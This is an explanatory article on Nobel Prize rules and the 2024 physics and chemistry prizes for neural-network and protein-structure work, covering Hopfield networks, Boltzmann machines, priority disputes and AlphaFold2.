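# Nobel Prizes for AI researchers and prizes for AI safety work

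## The Nobel rules and the two kinds of prize

The Nobel Prizes are yearly awards in physics, chemistry, medicine, literature and peace. The Swedish engineer Alfred Nobel founded them in his 1895 will, which included no prize for computing. But in 2024 the physics and chemistry prizes both went to work on artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether AI researchers should win Nobel Prizes, and if so for what. A newer group of prizes goes to people who try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The question about these prizes is more practical, namely whether an honour or a sum of money can bring about work that few people would otherwise do.

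Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products and passes on a result. The system learns these strengths from data through many small corrections. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. AI safety covers research and other work that aims to prevent serious harm from them, and alignment is the part that tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Capability and safety work overlap in practice, because a system that follows instructions better is often both safer and more useful. This makes it hard to reward safety work alone.

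### What Nobel asked for

Nobel signed his will in Paris on 27 November 1895. He left most of his estate, more than 31 million kronor, as a fund. The yearly income was to go in five equal parts to those who, during the preceding year, had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind". The Nobel Foundation, the private Swedish institution that manages his fortune, recounts in *Alfred Nobel's will* that his family opposed the prizes and the institutions he had chosen to award them refused to do so, which delayed the first awards until 1901.

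Nobel's exact words for each field matter in the cases below. The table quotes them from the English version in the Nobel Foundation's statutes, the rules that govern the prizes.

| Field | What Nobel asked for | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | "the most important discovery or invention within the field of physics" | Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences |
| Chemistry | "the most important chemical discovery or improvement" | Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences |
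| Physiology or medicine | "the most important discovery within the domain of physiology or medicine" | Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm |
| Literature | "the most outstanding work in an ideal direction" | Swedish Academy |
| Peace | "the most or the best work for fraternity between nations", "the abolition or reduction of standing armies" and "the holding and promotion of peace congresses" | A committee of five that the Norwegian parliament elects |

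Under Nobel's will, the physics prize can be given for a discovery or an invention, so somebody who builds a new device can win without finding a new law of nature. The invention must fall "within the field of physics", but Nobel did not define the field. The chemistry prize can be given for a discovery or an improvement, and the medicine prize only for a discovery. The economics prize is not in the will; Sweden's central bank set it up in 1968.

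The prize-awarding bodies listed in the table's last column, not the Foundation, choose the laureates (the people and organisations that receive a Nobel Prize). The Foundation's central task, according to its publication *The Nobel Prize organisation*, is to manage the fortune so that the prizes stay financially secure. Its board must put any proposed change to the statutes to the prize-awarding bodies before adopting it.

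### Who can win

Taken literally, Nobel's phrase "the preceding year" would limit each prize to work from the last twelve months. Almost no science could win on those terms, because other researchers need time to test a result. *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes*, an article in the magazine The Scientist, describes the conflict between rewarding recent achievements and rewarding well-tested ones, which arises because original work often meets resistance at first. §2 of the statutes resolves this by interpreting Nobel's phrase broadly. Prizes go to "the most recent achievements", and to older works "only if their significance has not become apparent until recently".

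That second clause can make older work eligible. The physicist Francis Halzen first presented his idea of using South Pole ice to catch neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, in 1988. Builders finished the IceCube observatory in 2011, and Halzen won the physics prize in October 2026, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). By the same reasoning, decades-old theory can become eligible when later applications make its value clear.

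The rules on sharing are tighter. Under §4 a prize-awarding body may split the money equally between two works, and two or three people who produced a work together receive the prize jointly. One half can therefore go to a single person and the other half to a pair, but no more than three people can share a prize. This limit dates from a settlement of 1898, in which some of Nobel's heirs gave up their claims on the estate on several conditions, including that a prize never be divided into more than three parts.

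By the Nobel Foundation's count, 38 of the 117 physics prizes up to 2023 went to three people, the maximum, while 32 went to two and 47 to one. In chemistry, 63 of 115 prizes went to one person. The limit is most awkward where large teams do the research. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concedes in *The nomination and decision process* that finding the key people behind such work is "demanding". Halzen won alone in 2026, although Mark Pearce, the chair of the physics committee, credited him with leading an international team of researchers and engineers who built the instrument.

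§4 of the Nobel statutes lets each prize-awarding body decide whether an institution or association may win its prize. By 2023 only the Peace Prize had gone to organisations, because the scientific bodies have customarily chosen individuals. The Academy could award the physics or chemistry prize to a whole team or laboratory without asking the Foundation to change §4.

Since 1974, the rules have barred posthumous prizes unless the winner dies after the announcement. Two people had won posthumously before then, the poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt in 1931 and the diplomat Dag Hammarskjöld in 1961. In 2011, the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet announced a medicine prize for Ralph Steinman without knowing that he had died three days earlier. The Foundation's board studied the purpose of the rule and let the award stand. The rule still means that a candidate may die while a committee waits for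 the significance of their work to become clear.

Under §5, a work can win only if "experience or expert scrutiny" has shown it to be of the outstanding importance that Nobel plainly meant. If no work under consideration qualifies, the prize-awarding body holds the money over for a year. If there is still no winner, the money goes into the Foundation's restricted funds. The prize-awarding bodies withheld prizes 49 times between 1901 and 2023, mostly around the two world wars. The Academy therefore never has to give the physics prize to work in a neighbouring field just because physics had a weak year, but it has not withheld that prize since 1942.

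A candidate also needs a nomination in writing from somebody with the right to make one. Personal applications don't count, under §7.

Secrecy makes all these rules hard to check from outside. §10 allows no appeal against a decision, bars the bodies from recording or revealing any disagreement over it, and keeps nominations and expert opinions closed for at least 50 years. Even then, the body decides case by case whether to give historians access. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* also bar the Academy from releasing material about a named person's research while that person is alive. The files on the 2024 awards will stay closed until the autumn of 2074 at the earliest. Until then, outsiders can only guess at the voters' thinking from the official citation, the press release and the scientific background paper that the Academy publishes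 with each prize.

### How the Academy chooses a physics laureate

The work starts more than a year ahead. Each September the Nobel Committee for Physics invites thousands of people to name candidates, and nobody can send in a name without an invitation or a standing right to propose. The Nobel Foundation's *Nomination and selection of physics laureates* lists who qualifies:

- members of the Academy, Swedish and foreign
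- members of the physics committee
- past physics laureates
- tenured professors of physical sciences in the Nordic countries
- holders of similar chairs at universities that the Academy selects, normally hundreds of them
- any other scientists whom the Academy wishes to ask

Physicists clearly dominate this list. Its last item, however, gives the Academy room to consult people from other fields, computer science included.

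Nominations must arrive by 31 January. According to an older count from the Nobel Foundation, they yield about 250 to 350 names, since several nominators often propose the same person. The committee then screens them. It formally has five members, though for many years it has also had extra voting members. The Academy elects the five for three-year terms, usually no more than three in a row.

From March to May the committee consults outside experts. A committee member in a ninth and final year of service described this stage in The Conversation's *I helped select the Nobel laureates in physics*. The committee picks out areas of physics that may have produced Nobel-quality work and asks experts in those areas for confidential reports. Each expert judges whether the discovery or invention is important enough for a prize and, if so, who contributed most. In early June the committee draws up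 a shortlist. Over the summer its members write sections of a report, meeting in person because the rules forbid them to discuss it by email or telephone. They finish the report at a retreat in August. It proposes up to three laureates and the wording of the citation, and every member signs it.

In September the report goes to the physics class, the group of physicists within the Academy. The class discusses it at two meetings and votes at the second on whether to support the committee. It can also ask for changes or make a different proposal. The full Academy then meets in early October. Every Swedish member present may vote, as may foreign members who live in Sweden, so non-physicists take part in the final decision. Members can still make new proposals at this meeting. The decision is by majority vote. The Academy's secretary general telephones the winners immediately afterwards, and the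 Academy announces the prize at noon the same day. The chemistry prize follows the same process, with its own committee and class.

A prize goes to a particular piece of work, and the committee has some freedom in choosing which. In the early 1920s it was under enormous pressure to honour Albert Einstein, as the committee member recounted in The Conversation, but some members doubted the theory of relativity. The committee compromised by giving him the prize for explaining the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a material. No prize named relativity until 2020. A citation therefore covers only the work the Academy was prepared to vouch for, which may be much less than what the laureate is famous for.

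The laureates receive a medal, a diploma and their share of the money on 10 December, the anniversary of Nobel's death. Each 2026 prize is worth 12 million Swedish kronor, about $1.21 million. This is a million kronor more than in 2025, and Gulf News, in *Nobel prize sum raised to $1.21 million for 2026* (2026), connected the increase to the prizes' 125th anniversary. Laureates in the same category divide the sum, so Halzen, the only winner in physics, receives all of it.

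### Recognition prizes and inducement prizes

A Nobel Prize is a recognition prize, which a committee gives for work already done that it judges important. Nobody promised Halzen a prize in 1988 for putting light sensors into the ice. For an inducement prize, a sponsor announces a goal in advance and pays whoever meets it. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for the US Congress, draws this distinction in *Federal Prize Competitions* and gives a clear example of an inducement prize. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won the money in 1927.

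The two kinds of prize distribute risk differently. Orteig owed nothing until a pilot succeeded, and he didn't have to guess which pilot that would be; everyone who tried and failed bore their own costs. The Congressional Research Service reports that US government offices have favoured inducement prizes for much the same reasons, and also because such contests attract people who have never received a government grant. It is less certain whether the contests produce more innovation. The same report found little information on the effects of federal prize competitions, and it cites experts who regard them as an addition to grants and contracts, which pay researchers before anyone knows the result. When the National Academies published *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), their committee was still collecting evidence on how well such prizes work and how they compare with grants.

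The judges of a recognition prize see the finished work before they decide, so they do not have to set a target in advance and can reward something that nobody thought to ask for. But the money comes too late to pay for the work. A recognition prize can change what researchers do only indirectly, through the hope of winning or the attention that an award brings to a subject.

The hard part of designing an inducement prize is usually defining the goal. A flight between two named cities is easy to describe and verify, but many problems have no such clear endpoint, so a sponsor may have to promise money for the best entry by a certain date. The National Research Council noted in *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) that these best-entry contests are likely to need more complex and more subjective judging than contests with a defined objective.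 The sponsor also risks paying for an entry that beats its rivals without solving the problem.

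## The 2024 physics prize for neural networks

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Each received half of the 11 million kronor. Hopfield is a theoretical physicist at Princeton University. Hinton, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, has a first degree in experimental psychology and a doctorate in artificial intelligence. In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Hopfield with a network that stores patterns and rebuilds them from damaged copies, and Hinton with a method that finds characteristic features in data on its own.

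Both men did this work in the 1980s, with networks that were tiny by today's standards. Whether it counts as physics depends largely on how the networks operate.

### The Hopfield network

People can often recall a whole song from a few notes. An associative memory does something similar: given part of an item, it returns the rest. Hopfield published a simple network of this kind in 1982. In the version that Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, describes, each unit has the value +1 (active) or −1 (inactive), and each pair of units has a connection with a weight that is the same in both directions. The state of the whole network then has an energy:

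E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over every pair of units

Here sᵢ is the current value of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. A pair of units lowers the energy if their values match and the weight is positive, or if their values differ and the weight is negative. This quantity is called energy because physicists use an identical formula for magnets, but it is not a physical energy that could be measured in joules.

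A network stores a pattern when the weight between each pair of units is set to the product of their values in the pattern. For example, a network of four units can store the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The table shows the six weights and what each pair adds to the sum, first at the stored pattern and then with unit 2 flipped, which gives the state (1, 1, 1, −1).

| Pair | Weight | Product at the stored pattern | Product with unit 2 flipped |
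|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 and 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | | 6 | 0 |
| Energy (minus the sum) | | **−6** | **0** |

To repair the damage, the network picks a unit at random, multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between the two, and adds up the results. The unit becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. For unit 2 the total is (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3, so the unit goes back to −1 and the energy falls from 0 to −6. If the network picks one of the other units first, nothing changes, because their totals (+1, +1 and −1) have the same signs as their current values. Eventually it picks unit 2 and recovers the pattern.

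With two units wrong, the energy is +2, and the network may settle on either the stored pattern or its mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1), which also has energy −6 although nobody chose to store it. Hinton (2024) explained in *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture* that where such a network ends up depends on where it started and on the order of the updates.

The energy never rises under this rule. Changing one unit affects only the pairs that include it, and the rule always sets the unit to the value that makes their combined energy lower. Since the network has a limited number of states, it must eventually stop. This argument requires symmetric weights and one update at a time. If all four units update at once from the state (−1, 1, 1, −1), the network alternates forever between that state and (1, −1, −1, 1).

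The network stores several patterns by adding up the products for each. The patterns interfere with one another, and Hopfield estimated that recall would work until the number of patterns reached about 15% of the number of units, so a network of 1,000 units could hold roughly 150. Physicists later calculated the limit exactly for very large networks and found that recall collapses suddenly at a threshold, in a phase transition like the one in which a heated magnet loses its magnetism.

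That result came from the theory of spin glasses, disordered materials whose atoms act as tiny magnets and pull on each other in conflicting directions. A Hopfield network that stores many random patterns is mathematically a kind of spin glass. The physicist Giorgio Parisi had recently solved the central model of these materials, so physicists had new methods to try on Hopfield's network.

### The Boltzmann machine

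A Hopfield network recalls patterns stored in it. Between 1983 and 1985, Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley developed a network that could learn what a class of data looks like and then produce new examples. They called it the Boltzmann machine, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.

They began by making the units noisy. A unit with a large positive total almost always switches on, but one with a total near zero behaves more like a coin toss. If the network runs for long enough, the probability of finding it in a given state s settles to

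P(s) ∝ exp(−E/T)

This is the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to describe systems such as gases. T acts as the temperature and sets the amount of noise. In the four-unit network at T = 1, the stored pattern is about 400 times as likely as any particular state with one unit wrong, and the network spends about 99% of its time in the pattern or its mirror image. At T = 6, the pattern is only 2.7 times as likely as such a state, and the network spends about 31% of its time in the pattern or its mirror image. The noise is useful because it lets the network escape a poor low-energy state, which Hopfield's version cannot do.

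The designers also added hidden units, which have no direct link to the data. Without them, the weights can only capture relationships between pairs of visible units, and some patterns don't show up in pairs. Suppose every image in a set of three-pixel images has an even number of black pixels, and each allowed image is equally common. Any two pixels then look like independent coin tosses, so a network with only those three units can't learn the rule, but one with enough hidden units can.

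The learning procedure compares the data with what the network produces by itself. The experimenter fixes the visible units to a training example, lets the hidden units settle, and records how often each pair of units is on together. Then the experimenter lets all the units run freely and records the same thing. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference:

Δwᵢⱼ ∝ pᵢⱼ(data) − pᵢⱼ(free)

The weight between two units goes up if they are on together more often with the data than in the free run, and down if less often. On average, each step makes the training data more probable under the network. Hinton compared the phase with data to being awake and the free run to dreaming. He found it remarkable that the difference in how often two units are on together in the two phases is the only information from the rest of the network needed to update the weight between them.

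The method was extremely slow because the network had to settle before each of the two measurements. The Nobel Committee for Physics wrote in *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that the machine was "initially of limited use". A practical version needed a simpler design, the restricted Boltzmann machine, in which every connection joins a visible unit to a hidden one. Bialek credits the design to Paul Smolensky. Hinton found a fast way to train it. His method has the network reconstruct the training example once and compares the reconstruction with the original, instead of waiting for the free run to settle.

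### How much of this is in today's systems

Modern neural networks learn by backpropagation. A program measures the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The procedure has no temperature and doesn't wait for the network to settle. Hinton helped make it famous in a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, and he said in his Nobel lecture that all neural networks now use it. But the prize did not centre on backpropagation. The Academy left it out of its press release, and the committee's longer document describes the 1986 paper as having "reinvented" a scheme that others had applied to related problems.

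The link between the Boltzmann machine and today's systems is mostly historical. In the early 2000s, many researchers thought networks with many layers were impossible to train. In 2006, Hinton and his colleagues showed that they could train a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines one layer at a time, then use the resulting weights as the starting point for training with backpropagation. In 2009, his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used this technique to beat existing methods at recognising fragments of speech, and by 2012 Google was using such a system for Android phones. Researchers then found other ways to choose the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines. Hinton called them "historical enzymes" because they made a transition possible and were not needed afterwards.

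Bialek says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are "very far from" both prizewinning networks. The central component of a large language model is attention, which selects the parts of a long text that matter for predicting the next word. Bialek thinks ChatGPT might have been developed without Hopfield's or Hinton's early models, although the research that actually led to it built on them.

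In 2016 Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov developed a modern version of Hopfield's network by replacing the squared term in its energy function with steeper functions. The original network's capacity grows in proportion to the number of units, N. With a cubic function it grows with N², and with an exponential function it grows exponentially. Bialek notes a mathematical connection between these newer networks and the transformer, the design used in large language models. That connection makes Hopfield's ideas relevant to understanding current systems, but it doesn't mean that anyone built the transformer from them.

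### The Academy's argument

The committee's main argument for treating the work as physics is that its ideas came from physics. It compares two of Hopfield's equations with standard ones from magnetism. The weighted total that decides a unit's value has the same form as the Weiss molecular field, which describes how atomic magnets in a solid line up. The energy function is the one physicists use for magnets like iron. According to the committee, Hopfield and Hinton used this resemblance to make "breakthrough methodological advances" in neural networks.

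The committee also justifies the prize by the usefulness of neural networks in physics and astronomy. Particle physicists used them in the search for the Higgs boson at CERN in the 1990s and in the analysis behind its discovery in 2012. Astronomers have used them to identify planets around other stars and to make a neutrino image of the Milky Way from data collected by IceCube, the South Pole detector for which Halzen later won his prize. Skuse (2024), in *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, suggests that this usefulness may matter most for a physics prize.

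The argument that the work counts as physics because physicists use it looks like the weaker one. Physicists rely just as heavily on computers and statistics, and nobody would call a new statistical test physics because CERN uses it. The networks in the citation also differ from those in the applications. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who directs the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, raised this problem on a machine-learning mailing list in March 2025, replying to *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford, 2025), an announcement of a discussion about the prize. He argued that the committee tried to make modern deep learning look as if it rested on physics-inspired networks, when the applications it listed depend on backpropagation. He is largely right about the applications. The committee can reply that restricted Boltzmann machines helped to make deep networks trainable, but that is a historical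 claim and does little to settle whether the work was physics.

The case for a physics prize therefore depends mostly on the work's origins in physics. That argument is much stronger for the two networks of the 1980s than for what came afterwards.

### Was it physics?

Some physicists objected within minutes of the announcement. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote on X that it was "hard to see that this is a physics discovery" and guessed that the Nobel had been "hit by AI hype". Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* collected his reaction and several others. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy replied that the work draws on concepts from physics, since both networks are built around energy. He also noted that Nobel Prizes have sometimes gone to very good engineering, such as the laser.

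Nobel's wording allows a physics prize for an invention, which supports Ananthaswamy on this point. The accusation of hype is harder to settle. The Academy honoured forty-year-old work less than two years after ChatGPT's release, but one would expect that timing whether it was following a fashion or its own rule that older work becomes eligible when its significance becomes apparent.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, complained that the research "falls into the field of computer science" and that physicists had lost their one day a year of public attention. Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, answered that the work combined physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, so it belongs to all four fields. Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, said that physics now includes many areas that were once outside it or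 did not exist, and that the prize should cover them too.

These replies address whether the work is physics, but not the lost opportunity for other physicists. Physics gets only one Nobel Prize a year, even when the winning work also belongs to other fields. Durrani (2024), in *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, defended the award but admitted that his magazine, Physics World, had expected a winner from condensed-matter physics, which had not won since 2016. Hinton had already received the Turing Award, widely regarded as the highest honour in computing. The computer scientist Wendy Hall blamed the choice on the lack of a Nobel Prize for computer science.

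Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think inspiration from physics was enough to justify the prize. He called Hinton's work phenomenal but told Reuters, in *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over company's AI research* (2024), that it neither developed "a new theory in physics" nor solved a longstanding problem in the field.

Hopfield can pass a version of this test. He gave physicists a new class of problems rather than solving an old one, and they obtained real results from it, including the phase transition in memory. The main online archive for physics preprints now has a category called "disordered systems and neural networks". Physicists later also found phase transitions in hard computing problems. Lenka Zdeborová, a Lausanne scientist who applies statistical physics to computing, added in Scientific American that researchers need the physicist's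 way of thinking to study machine learning. Her reply shows that physics is useful to machine learning, which is not quite what Giansiracusa had questioned.

Hinton's half is harder to defend. In The New World's *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?* (2024), the science writer Philip Ball rejects the objection for Hopfield, whose thinking he considers grounded in theoretical physics. "Hinton is another matter", he writes, although he grants that the Boltzmann machine had clear links with physics. Ball answers purists that the committee reads Nobel's will broadly, as a former vice-chair of the Nobel Foundation told him, which has already let it honour work in the earth sciences. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says it isn't entirely clear what Hinton won for or how it advanced physics.

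Hinton had not expected a physics prize. In the 1980s, he and Sejnowski were convinced that they had found how the brain works and would win the prize in physiology or medicine. They had in fact taken a distribution that physicists had used for about a century and applied it to a learning problem. This is an invention built with physics, and Alfred Nobel never said whether such an invention qualifies for the physics prize.

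Hopfield's own answer is that physics is defined by its approach. He called his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view* (2024). *John Hopfield on what physics is* (2024) reproduces a passage he wrote a decade earlier, in which he said that physics for him "was not subject matter" but the idea that one can take anything apart and understand it quantitatively. This definition clearly covers his network, but it also covers much of economics and engineering, so a prize committee can't use it to decide which work falls outside physics. In Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots*, Bialek makes the narrower claim that Hopfield introduced a point of view that had not existed before, rather than simply applying physics to another subject.

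Later writing from physics and neighbouring fields has mostly supported the award. *Emergence of brains* (2025), in the journal PRX Life, treats it as a celebration of new kinds of emergent phenomena, meaning behaviour found in a large system but not in its parts. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) defends the prize by citing the long shared history of neural networks and statistical physics. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, notes that Hopfield's half rested largely on a single 1982 paper. Many of these defenders work in the area the Academy honoured, so their approval is not surprising. Bialek is Hopfield's colleague at Princeton, and Parisi's theory of spin glasses supplied some of the tools.

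*Learning About Learning*, a teaching paper from January 2026, offers less partisan evidence. It reports that an undergraduate physics degree already covers many of the ideas needed to understand Hopfield's network, but that standard physics textbooks still leave the network out more than forty years after its introduction, and only specialist books include it.

### Who did it first

Other critics accepted that the work deserved a prize but thought the Academy had overlooked people who did it earlier. The reaction was especially strong in Japan. Hsiung (2024), in *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI, yet they're being written out*, quotes an editorial in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun arguing that "Japanese researchers should also have won".

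The main case concerns Shun'ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer. In 1972, ten years before Hopfield's paper, Amari published a network that stores patterns in its weights and recalls a complete pattern from a similar one. The weights are correlations between the patterns' entries, as in Hopfield's network. Hsiung, a historian at Durham University, calls the two networks mathematically equivalent. Hopfield's paper cited Amari, but for later work on a different subject. Amari confirmed this in Science Portal's interview *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks* and said he did not know what kind of mistake had led to it.

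Schmidhuber goes much further and calls the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He allows that the original omission may have been unintentional, but complains that Hopfield still failed to credit Amari's 1972 paper in a 2007 survey. Schmidhuber has an interest in how this history is told because he claims priority for some early deep-learning methods himself, so his dates are worth checking. The dates he gives for Amari's work are correct.

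The charge of plagiarism has much less support. Hopfield evidently knew Amari's name, but that doesn't show he had read the 1972 paper, and Hsiung describes the Japanese and North American groups as reaching their conclusions independently. The Nobel committee certainly knew about the earlier work. It lists Amari's paper, and another from 1972 by Kaoru Nakano, among six references on networks inspired by magnets, but does not name either man in the text.

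Schmidhuber himself credits Hopfield with analysing the network's storage capacity and proving that it settles when its units update one at a time. Amari's units all updated at once. Schmidhuber says this difference hardly matters in practice, which may be true of large networks, but it matters for the theory. The four-unit network above can alternate forever under simultaneous updates, so the proof that its energy always falls depends on updating one unit at a time. That falling energy is central to the Academy's case that the work was physics. Amari has the better claim to the prize if it was for the associative memory, and Hopfield does if it was for the energy landscape, although Bialek notes that William Little and others were already connecting neural networks with magnets in the 1970s.

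Stephen Grossberg of Boston University made a separate claim in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024), that he and Michael Cohen had a more general energy-like function before Hopfield. The physicist Sara Solla replied that Hopfield's first paper came out in April 1982, and that the journal that published Cohen and Grossberg's paper received it that August. Grossberg answered that they had first submitted it in 1980, to a journal that then closed. An outsider can't easily check that submission, but Cohen and Grossberg did publish in 1983, before Hopfield's second paper (1984), which extended his network to units with continuous values.

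The complaints about Hinton mostly concern methods other than the Boltzmann machine. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in 1965, and in 1967 Amari described a way to train the middle layers of a network. Seppo Linnainmaa published the method behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos later applied it to neural networks. The committee cites Linnainmaa and Werbos but, according to Schmidhuber, omits the work of the 1960s.

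Solla responded that Hinton won for the Boltzmann machine, not for backpropagation. The record supports Hinton and his co-authors on the Boltzmann machine's learning rule, because the nearest earlier model that Schmidhuber names, a 1975 model of spin glasses by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick, has no procedure for learning from data. But the committee also praised Hinton as "a leading figure" in the breakthrough that made deep networks trainable, and the work of Ivakhnenko and Lapa is relevant to that claim. Marcus quotes Steve Hanson, a longtime defender of Hinton, as agreeing that the committee did not know the history very well.

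The Academy could have added a third laureate to the two it chose. Amari was one obvious candidate, and Sejnowski, who found the Boltzmann machine's learning rule with Hinton, was another. The Academy's reasons for not naming a third will remain secret until at least 2074.

Amari did win the 2025 Kyoto Prize, which is often called Japan's equivalent of the Nobel, according to Kyoto Prize at Oxford's *2025 Kyoto Prize laureates announced* (2025). He responded more mildly to the physics award than his supporters did, congratulating both winners and writing that the research had origins "in Japan as well". He told Science Portal that he had considered leaving out "as well" but decided this would be disrespectful to earlier researchers such as Frank Rosenblatt, the American psychologist whose learning machine first drew Amari into the subject.

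## The 2024 chemistry prize and who gets credit for work done with AI

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the 2024 chemistry prize to three people who study proteins with computers, a day after it gave the physics prize for work on neural networks. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington in Seattle, received half of the chemistry prize "for computational protein design". Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, shared the other half "for protein structure prediction". The Academy's announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), listed the prize as 11 million kronor, so Baker received 5.5 million and Hassabis and Jumper received 2.75 million each.

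Hopfield and Hinton had won the physics prize for inventing two kinds of neural network, and critics asked whether that was physics. Hassabis and Jumper won for AlphaFold2, which used neural networks to solve a problem that chemists had recognised for half a century, so their award fits its field more easily. But AlphaFold2 came from a large team at a company and depended on decades of public research, so it is hard to say who deserves the credit. Credit is even harder to assign for the mathematical proofs that AI systems have since begun to produce with little human help.

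### From a sequence to a shape

Proteins do much of the chemical work in living cells. A cell builds each one as a string of amino acids, usually drawn from 20 kinds, and the string folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein does. The American scientist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein and found that it always folded back into the same shape. He concluded in 1961 that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape, which led to his 1972 chemistry prize.

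If Anfinsen was right, a chemist who knows a protein's sequence should be able to calculate its shape. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that nobody could do this by trying every possibility. The Academy's *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) gives his estimate that a protein of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes. A computer that tried a trillion shapes a second would need 10³⁵ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Real proteins fold within milliseconds, so they can't reach their shapes by random trial either.

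Chemists can also measure a protein's shape directly, mostly by firing X-rays at a crystal of it. John Kendrew and Max Perutz won the 1962 chemistry prize for the first structures obtained this way. But *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single structure can take months or years of work. By 2024 researchers had used X-rays to determine about 200,000 structures, but they knew of 200 million proteins.

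The most useful clues to a protein's shape came from related proteins in other species. Suppose that position 12 of a protein carries a positive charge, position 75 carries a negative one, and the two touch when the protein folds. If a mutation in some species makes position 12 negative, the two charges repel each other, and the protein may work only if position 75 changes too. Across many species, positions that touch therefore tend to change together, even when they are far apart in the string. *Starting at Go*, an article on machine learning and protein structure, dates the shift towards such statistical methods to around 2010, when researchers were realising that physics calculations alone would not be accurate enough.

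### How AlphaFold2 works

AlphaFold2 first searches databases for sequences related to the protein and lines them up in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position. In a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions, the network gradually builds an estimate of how the two lie relative to each other in space. It passes information back and forth between the tables many times, using the attention mechanism found in large language models.

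The estimates for different pairs have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A and C cannot be 15 units apart. Jumper and his colleagues therefore designed the network to revise its estimate for each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that include that pair.

In the last stage the network treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and rotates them into a structure. It then feeds its results back in and repeats the whole process, normally for three cycles. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure is, so biologists know which parts to trust.

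The team trained AlphaFold2 mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of experimentally measured structures. They then ran the network on about 350,000 sequences and kept its highest-confidence predictions. A fresh copy trained on both these predictions and the measured structures was considerably more accurate.

### The blind test

CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction), a competition running since 1994, gave researchers a good way to check such claims. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The organisers then compare the entrants' predictions with the measured structures.

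CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. The organisers lay the predicted structure over the real one, calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, and average the four percentages. A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4 would score (70 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 90.

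For years, according to the Academy, the best predictions of protein structures were only 40% accurate. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached almost 60% in 2018 and won that year's prediction competition, but a prediction needed 90% to count as a solution. The team then got stuck. Jumper, a fairly recent recruit who had simulated proteins for his doctorate, had ideas for improving the system, and he and Hassabis led the redesign.

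At CASP14, the 2020 competition, the redesigned system scored above 90 on about 70% of the targets, according to the review article *Where to From Here?*. Jumper and colleagues report a median error in the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold2 and 2.8 for the next best method, excluding the worst-placed 5% of each structure. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

CASP also ranks teams by how far they beat the average entry, added up over all the targets. In 2018 the first AlphaFold led the runner-up by 68.3 to 48.2, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. For 2020, *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives AlphaFold2 a total of 244.0 and the second team, which was Baker's, 92.1.

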